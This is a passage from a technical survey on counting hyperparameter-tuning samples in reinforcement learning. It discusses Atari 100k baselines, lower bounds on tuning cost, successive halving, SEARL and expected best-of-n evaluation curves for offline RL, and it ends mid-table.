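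The amount of computation in a run then depends mainly on the number of updates. Training BBF for a million steps with two updates per step takes 2.5 times as much computation as training it for 100,000 steps with eight, because the totals are 2 million and 800,000 updates. Readers can't tell from a sample-efficiency figure how much computation replaced the missing data unless the paper also reports the update count.

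### In defence of the original comparison

SimPLe was still a useful result. Researchers had generally not evaluated Atari agents at 100,000 interactions before, and the re-tests exist because Kaiser and colleagues gave van Hasselt and Kielak the games, the budget and the scores to beat. Kaiser and colleagues also openly reported that SimPLe did poorly with 20,000 interactions and was only level with ordinary PPO by 500,000.

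The re-tuned baselines also used development samples that nobody counted. Van Hasselt and colleagues write that they did not try to tune Rainbow exhaustively, but they don't report how many configurations they tried. The five variants in their ablations would have used 65 million interactions, 650 times the budget of a single run, if each ran on all 26 games with five seeds. Kielak states that eight updates per step worked best but doesn't report how many alternatives were tried, so OTRainbow was selected from an unknown number of configurations.

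These uncounted samples make it hard to say which method took less data to develop. But the original claim still fails, because it was about the final run, where the re-tuned Rainbows needed no more real data than SimPLe.

### Do settings carry over to a different budget?

Rainbow's trouble with short runs is a single case and may not be typical. Obando-Ceron and colleagues ran a much larger test, with about 108,000 runs, using data-efficient Rainbow and a version of DQN that other researchers had optimized for Atari 100k. They varied 12 hyperparameters on the 26 games and trained for both 100,000 and 10 million interactions.

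For each hyperparameter, they ranked the values they had tried and checked whether the order changed between conditions. Their measure takes the difference between each value's highest and lowest rank, divides it by the number of values minus one, and averages the results. If three values rank 1, 2, 3 in short runs and 3, 2, 1 in long ones, the differences are 2, 0 and 2, and the score is 0.67. A score of zero means the order never changed, and a high score means the hyperparameter probably needs tuning again.

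The best settings for 100,000 interactions mostly did not carry over to 10 million. The number of steps between updates was one of the two hyperparameters that most needed changing, which fits the re-tests. The other, surprisingly, was a tiny constant in the optimizer that mainly prevents numerical errors.

Settings carried over much better between the two agents at the same budget. Obando-Ceron and colleagues expected this, since both agents are variants of the same basic algorithm and make the same number of updates. This suggests that trying the new method's settings on a closely related baseline could improve many comparisons with little extra work.

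Hyperparameter choices transferred worst between games. The ranking of batch sizes (how many recorded steps go into each update) could reverse completely from one game to another. Tuning Rainbow on Pong alone would therefore have been risky even at the right budget. Data-efficient Rainbow scored −19.3 on Pong, barely better than random play, even though it did well on most of the other games.

Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, questions the choice of Rainbow itself. Many low-data studies, including SimPLe and both re-tests, assumed that the best algorithm for long runs was the one to beat in short runs. Korkmaz uses an existing result about simpler, linear algorithms to show why this can fail. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the reward lost while learning over K episodes is

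d√K + √d · I · K

where d is the number of features the algorithm uses to describe a situation, and I measures how badly those features can represent the true values. With few episodes, the first term dominates and a small, crude set of features loses less. With many, the second term takes over and a larger, more accurate set wins. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, but Korkmaz's experiments with them also found that rankings at one budget failed to predict rankings at the other. Re-tuning Rainbow made it a fairer baseline, but perhaps not the strongest one available.

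### Atari 100k in 2026

The best agents on the benchmark now score far higher than SimPLe. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports an average of 110% of the human score for a single model for all the games, and 114% for its reproduction of an earlier agent, STORM. *NASDAQ* (2026) includes an enhanced Rainbow among its baselines. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) copies its secondary design choices from competing methods, which addresses part of the problem SimPLe had by making differences in score easier to trace to the new idea.

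Researchers now develop and test agents on the same 26 games. For example, Schwarzer and colleagues compared network sizes, update rates and other design choices for BBF on these games. BBF then exceeded human level on them, as measured by the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all scores.

"Bigger, Better, Faster" also tested BBF on 29 other Atari games to check whether it had adapted to the original 26. BBF scored lower on the new games, but DQN's scores fell even more, so the new games are probably harder. Most of BBF's design choices helped more on the new games than on the old ones. This is good evidence against overfitting to the original 26 games, at least within Atari. BBF also stayed ahead of its predecessors when trained for a million steps with the same settings, while SR-SPR's lead over an older agent faded.

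In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026), Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox described MeanQ-BBF, an agent that averages the predictions of five BBF networks trained together. They kept nearly all of BBF's published settings and didn't tune the number of networks, so any tuning advantage belonged to the baseline rather than, as is usual, to the new agent. MeanQ-BBF still scored 0.96 against BBF's 0.84, where 1 is human level. However, the settings they reused came from work on the same 26 games, and they tested MeanQ-BBF on no others.

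Their other comparison is less convincing. They widened a single BBF network to about the size of all five combined without changing its settings, and its score fell to 0.72. They conclude that simply enlarging the network doesn't work. But those settings were chosen for a network a fifth of the size, much as Rainbow's had been chosen for longer training, and the larger network might do better with settings tuned for it.

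MeanQ-BBF also used about eight times as much computation as BBF when both agents made two updates per step. Raising BBF to eight updates per step takes only about four times as much computation, and Schwarzer and colleagues had already scored above 1.0 with that setting. For the same amount of computation, extra updates would therefore probably have helped BBF more than four extra networks did. Feigenbaum and colleagues expect more updates to help MeanQ-BBF too, but they lacked the computing resources to try it.

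## Adding tuning runs to the sample count

If tuning can decide which of two algorithms looks better, a sample count should include the samples used for tuning. In reinforcement learning, these can add a lot to the count because each configuration normally gathers its own data. In supervised learning, all configurations can share one dataset for both training and testing. Patterson and colleagues note that cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on one part of a dataset and tests on the rest, can be used to choose settings for almost any supervised algorithm, but they see no obvious way to do the same in reinforcement learning.

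An agent's settings affect the data it collects. An agent that explores less sees fewer parts of a maze, so its records are little help in predicting how an agent that explores more would have done. *Automatic tuning of hyper-parameters of reinforcement learning algorithms using Bayesian optimization* (2021) treats tuning as a way of influencing the dataset the agent learns from. Comparing the finished policies also requires new interaction, because each policy has to run in the environment to get a score.

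### Logarithmic and proportional costs

In *Ignoring Hyperparameter Tuning Costs Misleads the Development of Efficient RL Algorithms*, Tang and Zhang (2025) work out how much this difference matters. They use Θ for the set of configurations a researcher is willing to try and |Θ| for the number of configurations in it.

For supervised learning, they analyse a simple procedure. Split the N examples in half, train every configuration on the first half, test them all on the second and keep the best. The main danger is that a poor configuration gets lucky in the test. Keeping the chance of a misleading result below δ for one configuration takes a number of examples proportional to log(1/δ). With |Θ| configurations, each may mislead with a chance of only δ/|Θ|, so that the chances add up to no more than δ. The number of examples is then proportional to

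log(|Θ|/δ) = log|Θ| + log(1/δ)

With δ at 5%, this comes to 3.0 for one configuration and 7.4 for 81. Choosing among 81 configurations therefore takes about 2.5 times as many examples as testing one, apart from a constant factor for splitting the data. Eight hyperparameters with three values each make 6,561 configurations, but choosing among them takes only about 3.9 times as many examples as testing one, apart from the same constant factor.

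In online reinforcement learning, the equivalent procedure divides a budget of T episodes equally, trains each configuration for T/|Θ| episodes and keeps the best policy. Suppose that a single configuration falls short of the best possible policy by √(C/T), where C reflects the difficulty of the problem. After dividing the budget, and leaving out logarithms, the shortfall is

√(C · |Θ| / T)

Reaching the same quality as a single well-chosen configuration now takes |Θ| times as many episodes, where |Θ| is the number of configurations, such as 81 or 6,561. The exact version of this bound does not include the extra episodes needed to compare the finished policies.

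The cost above is for one simple procedure, but Tang and Zhang also prove a lower bound for every tuner that treats the learning algorithm as a black box, meaning that it can run configurations and get their scores but has no information about how they work. No such tuner can guarantee, with a probability above one half, a policy as good as the best configuration would typically find in 2T/|Θ| episodes. The proof relies on the fact that black-box configurations can't share data, and that the tuner can't safely drop any of them because one that starts badly may later overtake the rest.

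The factor of 2 comes from a counting argument. In the invented example, method A has 81 configurations and 8.1 million samples, so an equal share is 100,000 samples and twice that is 200,000. At most 40 configurations can get more than 200,000 samples, since 41 would need over 8.2 million. Suppose all 81 learning curves look identical for the first 200,000 samples, and then one rises sharply. If it is equally likely to be any of the 81, the tuner has less than an even chance of running it long enough to see the rise. Better scheduling doesn't help, because nothing distinguishes the good configuration before that point.

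The two bounds agree up to constant and logarithmic factors, so dividing the budget equally is about the best a tuner can do in the worst case.

Tang and Zhang call the cost exponential in the number of hyperparameters. This describes a full grid search, which has |Θ| = k^m configurations when each of m hyperparameters takes k values. The supervised cost grows linearly in m because it depends on log|Θ|, which is m log k. A researcher who tries 20 configurations needs samples for only those 20, whether the algorithm has three hyperparameters or Rainbow's 25, but the number of hyperparameters affects how good the best of the 20 is likely to be.

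### Searching less than the full grid

Random search draws configurations at random from the allowed ranges. Suppose a configuration works only if each of four settings falls in the best third of its range. One configuration in 81 then works, and a researcher needs about 240 draws for a 95% chance of finding one. If only two of the four settings matter, one in nine works and 26 draws are enough, however many unimportant settings the algorithm has. Eimer and colleagues found that one or two hyperparameters dominate in each environment, which suggests that the second case is common.

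Without such structure, random search has no advantage. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) points out that the number of tries it needs then grows exponentially with the number of hyperparameters. The same is true of Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to choose the next configuration.

Researchers can also test fewer configurations by tuning one hyperparameter at a time, if the best value of each doesn't depend on the others. With three values each, four hyperparameters then take 9 configurations instead of 81, and eight take 17 instead of 6,561. According to Vandergrift and colleagues, Rainbow's inventors tuned its most sensitive hyperparameters roughly this way.

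Eimer and colleagues found almost no complex interactions on Pendulum and Acrobot, which supports this shortcut, though both are simple tasks. They also found that very different configurations could perform equally well on Acrobot, and suggested interactions as one possible reason. For example, one tuner combined a low learning rate with more passes over the data.

### Stopping bad runs early

The largest potential saving comes from dropping configurations before they finish. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied a method called successive halving, which trains all configurations briefly, drops the worse half, trains the rest for longer and repeats until one remains. Li and colleagues normally keep only the best third. For method A's 81 configurations, the rounds would look like this:

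| Round | Configurations | Samples for each | Samples in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1,235 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 27 | 3,704 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 9 | 11,111 | 100,000 |
| 4 | 3 | 33,333 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The total is 500,000 samples, or five full runs instead of 81. But the first round may be much too short. Data-efficient Rainbow collects 1,600 steps before it starts to learn, so this schedule would discard 54 configurations before any of them started learning.

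Hyperband, Li and colleagues' method, hedges against this by repeating the search, each time with fewer configurations and a longer first round, until the last search trains every configuration in full. Here, the five searches together would test 143 configurations and use about as much training as 25 full runs.

Jamieson and Talwalkar's analysis shows when early stopping pays. Let Δᵢ be the difference between the final loss of configuration i and that of the best one, and let t(x) be the number of steps after which every curve stays within x of its final value. Two configurations are certain to be in the right order once both curves are within half their final difference. To be sure of finding the best of n configurations, it is enough to have a total budget of

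- n · t(Δ₂/2) with equal division, where configuration 2 is the closest rival;
- about 2 log₂ n · [t(Δ₂/2) + t(Δ₃/2) + … + t(Δₙ/2)] with successive halving.

Successive halving uses fewer samples on configurations that are easy to rule out, while equal division uses as many on them as on the closest rival to the best configuration. But for 81 configurations, the guarantee for successive halving includes a factor of about 14, after rounding up the logarithm, so it is better than the guarantee for equal division only if most configurations are much easier to rule out than the closest rival.

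In practice, nobody knows t(x) in advance, so a tuner can never be certain that a configuration isn't the best, as Jamieson and Talwalkar acknowledge. Tang and Zhang's lower bound relies on the same fact, so the two papers don't contradict each other. Whether early stopping works depends on whether real learning curves resemble the worst case.

Tuning runs in supervised learning mostly don't need to be full length. Jamieson and Talwalkar typically reached comparable accuracy about ten times faster than their baselines, and Li and colleagues report speedups of 5 to 30 times over Bayesian optimization. In reinforcement learning, Eimer and colleagues found that, averaged over five seeds, good configurations tended to learn quickly and bad ones deteriorated soon after training began. Individual seeds followed this pattern far less consistently, and some runs of mediocre configurations beat the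 best runs of better ones. A tuner that judges each configuration by one short run could easily drop the wrong one.

*ARLBench* (2024), a benchmark for tuning methods, calls the relation between settings and performance "complex and changing". If the best settings change during training, early results predict final ones less reliably. The lower bound is probably too pessimistic for most tasks, but the speedups from supervised learning may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

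### Sharing experience: SEARL

The lower bound's other assumption, that configurations can't share data, is false for off-policy algorithms, a large family that includes DQN. These algorithms can learn from experience that a different policy collected, while on-policy algorithms such as PPO need fresh data from the current policy. *Sample-Efficient Automated Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Franke, Köhler and colleagues, 2020) introduced SEARL, a tuner for off-policy algorithms that trains 20 agents with different settings on one shared memory.

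In each round of SEARL, each of the 20 agents first plays a complete episode or at least 250 steps, so the group adds at least 5,000 steps to a shared memory. SEARL keeps the agent with the highest score and fills the other 19 places by repeatedly picking three agents at random and copying the best of them. It then makes at most one random change to each agent, such as a new learning rate, a different activation function or a larger network. When it enlarges a network, it keeps the trained weights, much as OpenAI's surgery did. Finally, every agent trains on the shared memory, making one update for every two steps the group took in that round.

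Franke and colleagues tested SEARL with TD3, an off-policy algorithm for continuous control, on five simulated robot tasks. They compared it with random search and with population-based training, which also copies and changes agents during training but lets each agent learn only from its own experience.

| | Random search | Population-based training | SEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configurations or agents | 20 | 20 | 20 |
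| Interactions | 20 million | 20 million | 2 million |
| Updates per agent | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |

SEARL reached the same rewards with up to ten times fewer interactions. It ended with better performance than random search on two of the five tasks and better performance than population-based training on four, though it performed poorly on Reacher, where episodes are very short. Removing the shared memory reduced SEARL's performance more than removing any other part, which is good evidence that sharing it accounts for most of the saving.

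SEARL used a tenth as much data as random search but made as many updates, 20 million in total across its 20 agents. The re-tuned Rainbows also benefited from using more computation per sample, although SEARL's early updates took less computation because its networks started small.

Franke and colleagues describe the tuning as almost free because it takes 2 million interactions, only twice as many as a single TD3 run. That is fair for tuning a new task with a finished SEARL, but the figure leaves out any interactions used to develop SEARL itself, which has its own settings, such as the number of agents and the kinds of change allowed. The search also covered only learning rates, activation functions and network sizes.

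Franke and colleagues expect little or no saving in samples for on-policy algorithms. The lower bound is therefore most relevant to PPO and similar algorithms, which are the ones Tang and Zhang tested.

### Automated tuners and lucky seeds

Eimer and colleagues compared automated tuners with published, hand-tuned settings. Their most reliable tuner was DEHB, which combines Hyperband with an evolutionary search that builds new configurations out of earlier ones. They gave it a budget equal to 16 or 64 full runs. On Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, the baseline was IDAAC, the method behind the 810-run search. On Brax, a robot simulator, it was PPO with published settings of unknown origin. The scores below are averages on seeds that played no part in tuning:

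| Task | Published settings | DEHB, 16 runs | DEHB, 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (Brax) | 3,448 | 4,288 | 4,696 |
| HalfCheetah (Brax) | 6,904 | 4,928 | 8,039 |
| Humanoid (Brax) | 3,235 | 3,167 | 5,205 |
| Bigfish (Procgen) | 6.8 | 11.9 | 9.4 |
| Climber (Procgen) | 4.1 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Plunder (Procgen) | 11.8 | 8.6 | 8.7 |

With 64 runs, DEHB did better than the published settings on all three robot tasks. Eimer and colleagues conclude that it also matched or outperformed the 810-run search on Procgen, but its average was higher on only one of the three games. They count any result within one standard deviation of the best as a tie, and the spread was wide (±5.5 points for IDAAC on Plunder). The experiment shows that a much smaller search can get close to the results of an 810-run grid, but it doesn't show that the smaller search did just as well.

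The size of the saving depends on how one counts seeds, because Eimer and colleagues tuned across five. The 64 runs are about a thirteenth of 810, but if each stands for five training runs, the search took 320, and the saving over 810 single runs is only about 2.5 times.

Using fewer seeds is risky because a tuner that picks the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick a lucky one. On Ant, random search with the larger budget found settings that scored 6,344 on the tuning seeds and 669 on new seeds. On HalfCheetah, the score fell from 7,891 to 950. DEHB's score on Ant fell less, from 7,170 to 4,696. A paper that compares its own method on tuning seeds with a baseline on new seeds could therefore report a big improvement where there is none.

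Tuning on more seeds doesn't reliably improve scores. On Acrobot, where lower scores are better, random search improved from 137 with one tuning seed to 99 with three, but DEHB got worse, going from 341 to 381. Eimer and colleagues nevertheless recommend using at least five tuning seeds and separate seeds for testing. Tuning each configuration then takes at least five times as many samples as it would with one seed. Counting only configurations leaves out this increase.

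### Two rules for counting

Franke and colleagues propose counting every interaction with a new task, starting with the researcher's first. If tuning consisted of separate trials, they take the learning curve of the best configuration and multiply its step counts by the number of trials. For example, if the best of 20 trials reached a certain score after 300,000 steps, the adjusted curve reaches it after 6 million.

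Tang and Zhang propose a measure called effective sample complexity:

effective sample complexity = |Θ| × T(ε)

Here T(ε) is the number of episodes the best configuration needs to get within ε of the best possible policy. For a grid search, this is the same as stretching the curve. Method A's figure is the 8.1 million samples already calculated. The two rules differ when a tuner stops runs early or shares data. Franke and colleagues count the interactions that took place, while Tang and Zhang still count as many samples for every configuration as for the best one.

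In their experiments, Tang and Zhang set the target at the 90th percentile of returns across all the algorithms and configurations in the comparison. Adding one strong algorithm therefore raises the target for all the others. Dorner's definition of sample efficiency requires figures to refer to the same score, but figures from two such comparisons would not.

Their second measure is for cases where rewards during learning also matter. If Vₜ is the expected reward of the best configuration's policy at episode t, then

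effective area under the curve = |Θ| × (V₁ + V₂ + … + V_{T/|Θ|})

If a total budget of 3 million steps is split evenly among configurations, only the first 333,000 steps of each learning curve are used for a grid of 9, and only the first 37,000 for a grid of 81. A large grid therefore hurts most when the budget is small. The penalty gradually disappears as the budget grows and each configuration's performance has time to level off.

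The measure comes from a version of the lower bound for regret, which is the reward lost during learning compared with always following the best policy. If a single configuration's regret grows like √T, the bound for a tuner grows like √(|Θ|T/2). For 81 configurations, that is about 6 times as much regret, far less than the factor of 81 for samples. Tang and Zhang say the best known tuner doesn't reach this bound, and dividing time equally among configurations can do much worse because most of it may go to bad ones.

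The effective area is optimistic because it treats all 81 configurations as if they earned the same rewards as the best one. This assumption could be badly wrong for an agent that learns on a real machine. Vandergrift and colleagues point out that standard tuning restarts the environment for every configuration and then discards the losing trials, which is possible only in a simulator. In a water treatment plant, a bad configuration would have effects that a restart can't undo.

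Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning*, suggest limiting tuning instead of adding its samples to the count. They object to testing each Atari configuration for 200 million frames and then reporting results over the same 200 million. They propose that researchers tune on only a small percentage of an agent's lifetime and then keep the settings fixed. This is closer to what an engineer could do with a real system, but it doesn't measure how many samples tuning used.

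### PPO, GAE and GRPO

Tang and Zhang applied their measures to three related algorithms on five simulated robot tasks from MuJoCo. The algorithms use the same objective to update the policy but differ in how they determine whether an action turned out better than expected.

Plain PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and subtracts the prediction from the reward that followed. PPO+GAE (generalized advantage estimation) relies partly on the critic's later predictions as well, and a setting called λ controls how much. GRPO, a method first developed for language models, has no critic and compares each result with the average of a group. Each algorithm had three values per hyperparameter:

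| | Hyperparameters tuned | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Policy learning rate, entropy bonus | 9 |
| Plain PPO | The same, plus critic learning rate | 27 |
| PPO+GAE | The same as plain PPO, plus λ | 81 |

The entropy bonus rewards the policy for staying random, which encourages exploration. Each configuration ran ten times per task, for 3 million steps each time, and the ten curves were averaged.

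Comparing only the best configurations, as most papers do, puts PPO+GAE first, plain PPO second and GRPO last. When the samples from tuning runs are included, plain PPO moves ahead of PPO+GAE on both measures. GRPO stays last even though it has by far the smallest tuning grid. It never reached the target on two of the five tasks, so its effective sample complexity on those tasks is infinite.

Counting tuning runs puts plain PPO ahead of PPO+GAE because plain PPO has a smaller tuning grid. Adding λ triples the number of configurations, so PPO+GAE has to reach the target in less than a third of plain PPO's samples to stay ahead. PPO+GAE learned faster than plain PPO, but evidently less than three times as fast.

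This result is weaker evidence about GAE than it seems. When λ is 1, the critic's later predictions cancel out of the GAE formula, leaving plain PPO. The experiment therefore compares PPO with λ fixed at 1 to the same algorithm with λ tuned over 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. It shows that trying three values of λ didn't help enough to justify tripling the number of configurations. A researcher could instead fix λ at 0.95, the value in the published PPO settings that Eimer and colleagues used for Brax. PPO+GAE would then have 27 configurations, the same as plain PPO, and might well come first again.

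Tang and Zhang found similar evidence in their other experiment, where they let some hyperparameters vary from task to task and fixed the rest at one value for all five tasks. Both measures usually got worse as more hyperparameters varied, and they conclude that tuning one or two is often better than tuning all four. When only one could vary, the best choice was λ, the same hyperparameter that made PPO+GAE look inefficient in the experiment described above.

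### Objections to charging by grid size

The most obvious problem is that authors choose their own grids. With five values per hyperparameter instead of three, the same PPO+GAE algorithm would have 625 configurations, and its sample count would rise by a factor of 7.7 unless the finer grid contained a much faster configuration. Authors could also make a method look more sample-efficient by listing only values they already know to be good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends that papers state the search space for each algorithm and give every algorithm a comparable opportunity to perform well. That would make such choices visible, but the sample count would still depend on them.

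Kuznetsov, Grishin and colleagues (2021), in *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning*, used a count that is less sensitive to the grid. They built agents that adjust one hyperparameter during training, and asked how many values a researcher would have to try, on average, for the ordinary version to do as well as one self-adjusting run. For an algorithm called TQC, the answer was between two and four on nine of ten tasks and more than six on the other. The grid had six values, so counting the whole grid would have given six every time. Adding more values between the existing ones would increase |Θ| but would probably change this average very little. The drawback is that the count depends on the performance level chosen as the target.

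Counting tuning samples by grid size also leaves out any earlier work that narrowed the grid. The policy learning rates in Tang and Zhang's experiment run from 0.00001 to 0.0001, a range that makes sense only because earlier researchers had tried others. Their grid for a fourth algorithm, which differs from PPO+GAE only in rescaling its estimates, has different ranges for three of the four hyperparameters. Perhaps somebody adjusted those ranges after seeing preliminary runs, but a reader couldn't tell from the size of either grid.

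The experiment with fixed settings has the same gap. When no hyperparameter varies between tasks, |Θ| is 1 and tuning adds nothing to the sample count. But Tang and Zhang chose that configuration by its average result on the same five tasks, after running all 81 configurations on each. Franke and colleagues' rule would count those runs because it starts counting at first contact with a task. It would not account for knowledge gained from other tasks, and it works only if researchers keep complete records.

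Finally, T(ε) is the time that the best configuration needed, but someone doing the search doesn't yet know which configuration is best or when it is safe to stop. Tang and Zhang identified the best one from averages of ten runs. For PPO+GAE, that took 81 configurations × 10 runs × 3 million steps, or 2.43 billion steps per task. Their formula gives at most a tenth of that, 243 million steps, if the best configuration reaches the target.

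For this reason, they describe effective sample complexity as a lower bound on the true cost of tuning. That is correct if every configuration has to run for as long as the winner. It is not correct for a tuner that stops bad runs early or shares experience, which may use far fewer samples. Method A's 81 configurations could have any of these costs:

| What the count includes | Samples |
|---|---|
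| The final run only | 0.1 million |
| One search that keeps the best third in each round, if it finds the winner | 0.5 million |
| Effective sample complexity | 8.1 million |
| Every configuration in full, on five seeds | 40.5 million |

A count of all interactions used, including those from every seed and abandoned trial, measures a project's sample use better than any formula based on the tuning grid. The count still depends on both the algorithm and the skill of whoever tuned it, since a careless search can make an easily tuned algorithm appear to need many samples. Separating the two requires results at several tuning budgets, which show how much each additional trial improved performance.

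## Reporting performance for each tuning budget

A paper can report how good a method's best configuration is likely to be after one trial, after two, and so on, instead of giving one total. Readers can then compare methods at their own tuning budget. *Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) introduced a way to plot these estimates as a curve using an ordinary random search, without extra training runs.

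### The expected best of n configurations

Suppose a researcher draws n configurations at random, trains each one and keeps the best. Let V be the score of a single random configuration. The best score is v or lower only if all n scores are, and because the draws are independent, the chance of that is P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. Subtracting the chance that all n scores are below v leaves the chance that the best is exactly v. The expected best score is therefore

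Σ v · [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

where the sum runs over all possible scores.

For example, take a method with five equally likely configurations that score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100:

| Best score | Chance with n = 1 | Chance with n = 2 | Chance with n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 4% | 0.03% |
| 40 | 20% | 12% | 1% |
| 60 | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| 80 | 20% | 28% | 25% |
| 100 | 20% | 36% | 67% |
| **Expected best** | **60** | **76** | **92** |

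A rival method that scores 70 with every configuration has the higher expected score at n = 1 and the lower one from n = 2 onwards. A paper that reported only the best configurations would show 100 against 70, which doesn't help someone who can run only one trial. In online reinforcement learning, the tuning budget converts directly into samples. If each run takes 100,000 samples, reaching an expected score of 76 takes two runs, or 200,000 samples.

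Unlike effective sample complexity, the curve hardly depends on how finely the researcher divides each range.

Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random configurations of each of two programs that classify the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had the higher expected accuracy for budgets below ten trials, and a neural network overtook it after that. But a trial of the network took 39 seconds on a GPU, while a trial of logistic regression took 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor. Ten trials of the network took about as long as 250 of logistic regression, so logistic regression would stay ahead for longer if the budget were measured in seconds.

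The curve can also give a rough idea of how much tuning an earlier paper did not report. For the question-answering model BiDAF, random search needed 55 trials, or about 18 days on one GPU, before its expected best score matched the published one. Dodge and colleagues suspect that BiDAF's inventors relied on some mix of intuition and extensive tuning, neither of which they reported. Such omissions were common at the time. Of 50 papers sampled from a 2018 language-processing conference, 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the ranges searched.

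### How reliable the curve is

Researchers don't know the true probabilities in the formula, so they substitute the shares among the configurations they tried. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this biases the estimate, usually downwards. If the five scores in the example are a sample from a much larger set of configurations, the formula still includes pairs that contain the same configuration twice. The unbiased version averages over only the ten pairs of different configurations, which gives 80 instead of 76.

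Dodge's team replied with *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021), which compared three estimators. The two biased estimators led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which of two models was better, probably because their estimates vary less from one sample of configurations to another.

The average can also misrepresent what a researcher should expect. In the example, the average after five trials is 92, but two researchers in three would find the configuration that scores 100. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) favours the median, which is 100 here, and provides confidence bands for the whole curve that are valid for any distribution of scores. Without such bands, readers can't tell whether two curves cross only by chance.

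The formula also requires independent random draws. Bayesian optimization and other tuners that learn from earlier trials don't meet this condition, so estimating an expected curve for them requires repeating the entire search several times.

### Offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed, previously recorded dataset. It suits a factory or hospital that has years of records but can't let an untrained agent experiment. The training needs no new samples, but researchers often train policies with many configurations, run all of them in the environment and publish the best score. Without a simulator, those runs would have to take place on the real system.

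*Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (November 2026) observes that many benchmarks still report results with settings chosen separately for each dataset, and that this can make the results overly optimistic for practical use.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, adapted the best-of-n curve to this problem. Their budget is the number of trained policies that a researcher runs in the environment before keeping the best, and they call the result expected online performance. They applied it to scores that the developers of NeoRL, an offline benchmark, had released. These are some of the results for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot:

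| Algorithm | Configurations tried | 1 policy run | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3 | 1,794 | 2,057 | 2,179 | – | – | 2,179 |
| CQL | 30 | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,072 | 2,161 | 2,391 | 2,832 |
| CRR | 12 | 1,013 | 1,339 | 1,477 | 1,545 | 1,636 | 1,668 |
| BREMEN | 12 | 883 | 1,148 | 1,318 | 1,439 | 1,691 | 1,795 |

CRR is ahead of BREMEN with a budget of four policies and behind it with eight. The table has no columns for budgets of five, six or seven, so the switch may come anywhere from five to eight.

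Behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, does best with budgets of up to four configurations. CQL, which gives low value estimates to actions that the data don't cover, finishes about 650 points ahead, but its score is the best of 30 configurations and behavioural cloning's is the best of three. We can't tell from these data how well behavioural cloning would have done with 30.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov therefore ran their own experiments in energy management, finance and industrial control, giving every algorithm the same search budget. Behavioural cloning was again competitive when only a few policies could be run, so unequal tuning is unlikely to be the only reason it does well.

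A budget counted in policies doesn't show how many samples were used, and that number can be large. In these new experiments, each score was an average over 100 episodes for each of three seeds. Episodes in the energy and industrial tasks last up to 1,000 steps, so evaluating one configuration could take 300,000 steps.

The curve also does not measure the damage a bad policy might do during testing. In the example with five configurations, the best of five trials scores 92 on average, but the worst scores 28, and a real machine would have to run that policy too. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov acknowledge that their measure is of limited use where failures are dangerous.

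### Spending a budget of episodes

Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, measure the budget in single episodes, which is closer to a count of samples. The budget applies to a method, which they define as an algorithm together with a range for each hyperparameter, and the ranges must stay the same for every dataset. Otherwise, researchers could pick a convenient range for each task and present several methods under one name.

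Their procedure has five steps:

1. Draw configurations at random from the fixed ranges and train a policy on the recorded data with each. The experiments used 20 policies per algorithm and dataset.
2. Run every policy for many episodes and store the score of each episode.
3. Pick eight of the policies at random and simulate a search among them. For each trial, a tuning algorithm chooses one policy and sees one of its episode scores.
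4. After each trial, take the policy that currently looks best and record its true average score.
5. Repeat the simulated search 500 times and average the results.

The tuning algorithm is a bandit algorithm, which adds a bonus to each policy's average score so far and runs the policy with the highest sum. The bonus is large for policies it has seldom run, so it runs promising policies in most episodes but occasionally tries the others.

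On one Hopper dataset, an algorithm called ReBRAC produced some policies with a mediocre average but a few spectacular episodes. Because each trial was a single episode, the bandit became more likely to prefer one of these "distractors" to a steadier and better policy as it tried each policy for the first time. For a while, more testing therefore led to worse choices. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's curve can't show such a dip because it is calculated as if running a policy revealed its true average.

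Jackson and colleagues compared ten algorithms on nine datasets, and none was always best. ReBRAC came first for at least one tuning budget on five datasets, and IQL, which avoids estimating the value of actions missing from the data, did so on four. On the datasets outside simulated locomotion, three algorithms that learn a model of the environment never ranked above sixth or beat behavioural cloning. Their inventors had tested them only on locomotion tasks.

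The bandit chooses among only eight policies, so it can't do better than the best of them, however many episodes it runs. The curves show how quickly someone can find a good policy in a small set, but they don't show what a search over 50 configurations would find. Jackson and colleagues encourage others to try different numbers of policies.

### The protocol in use

Two papers from 2026 use this protocol for agents that learn from recorded data to reach a chosen goal. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plots curves of up to 200 evaluations for its new method, LAVL, and an older one, HIQL, on six datasets. Each simulated search picks eight of 24 trained policies.

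Bae, Hwang and colleagues (October 2026), in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, used it for BGP, a method that plans routes around unreliable shortcuts. The task was to steer a simulated four-legged robot through a maze with teleporters. They searched a grid of 60 configurations:

| Evaluation episodes | Expected success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
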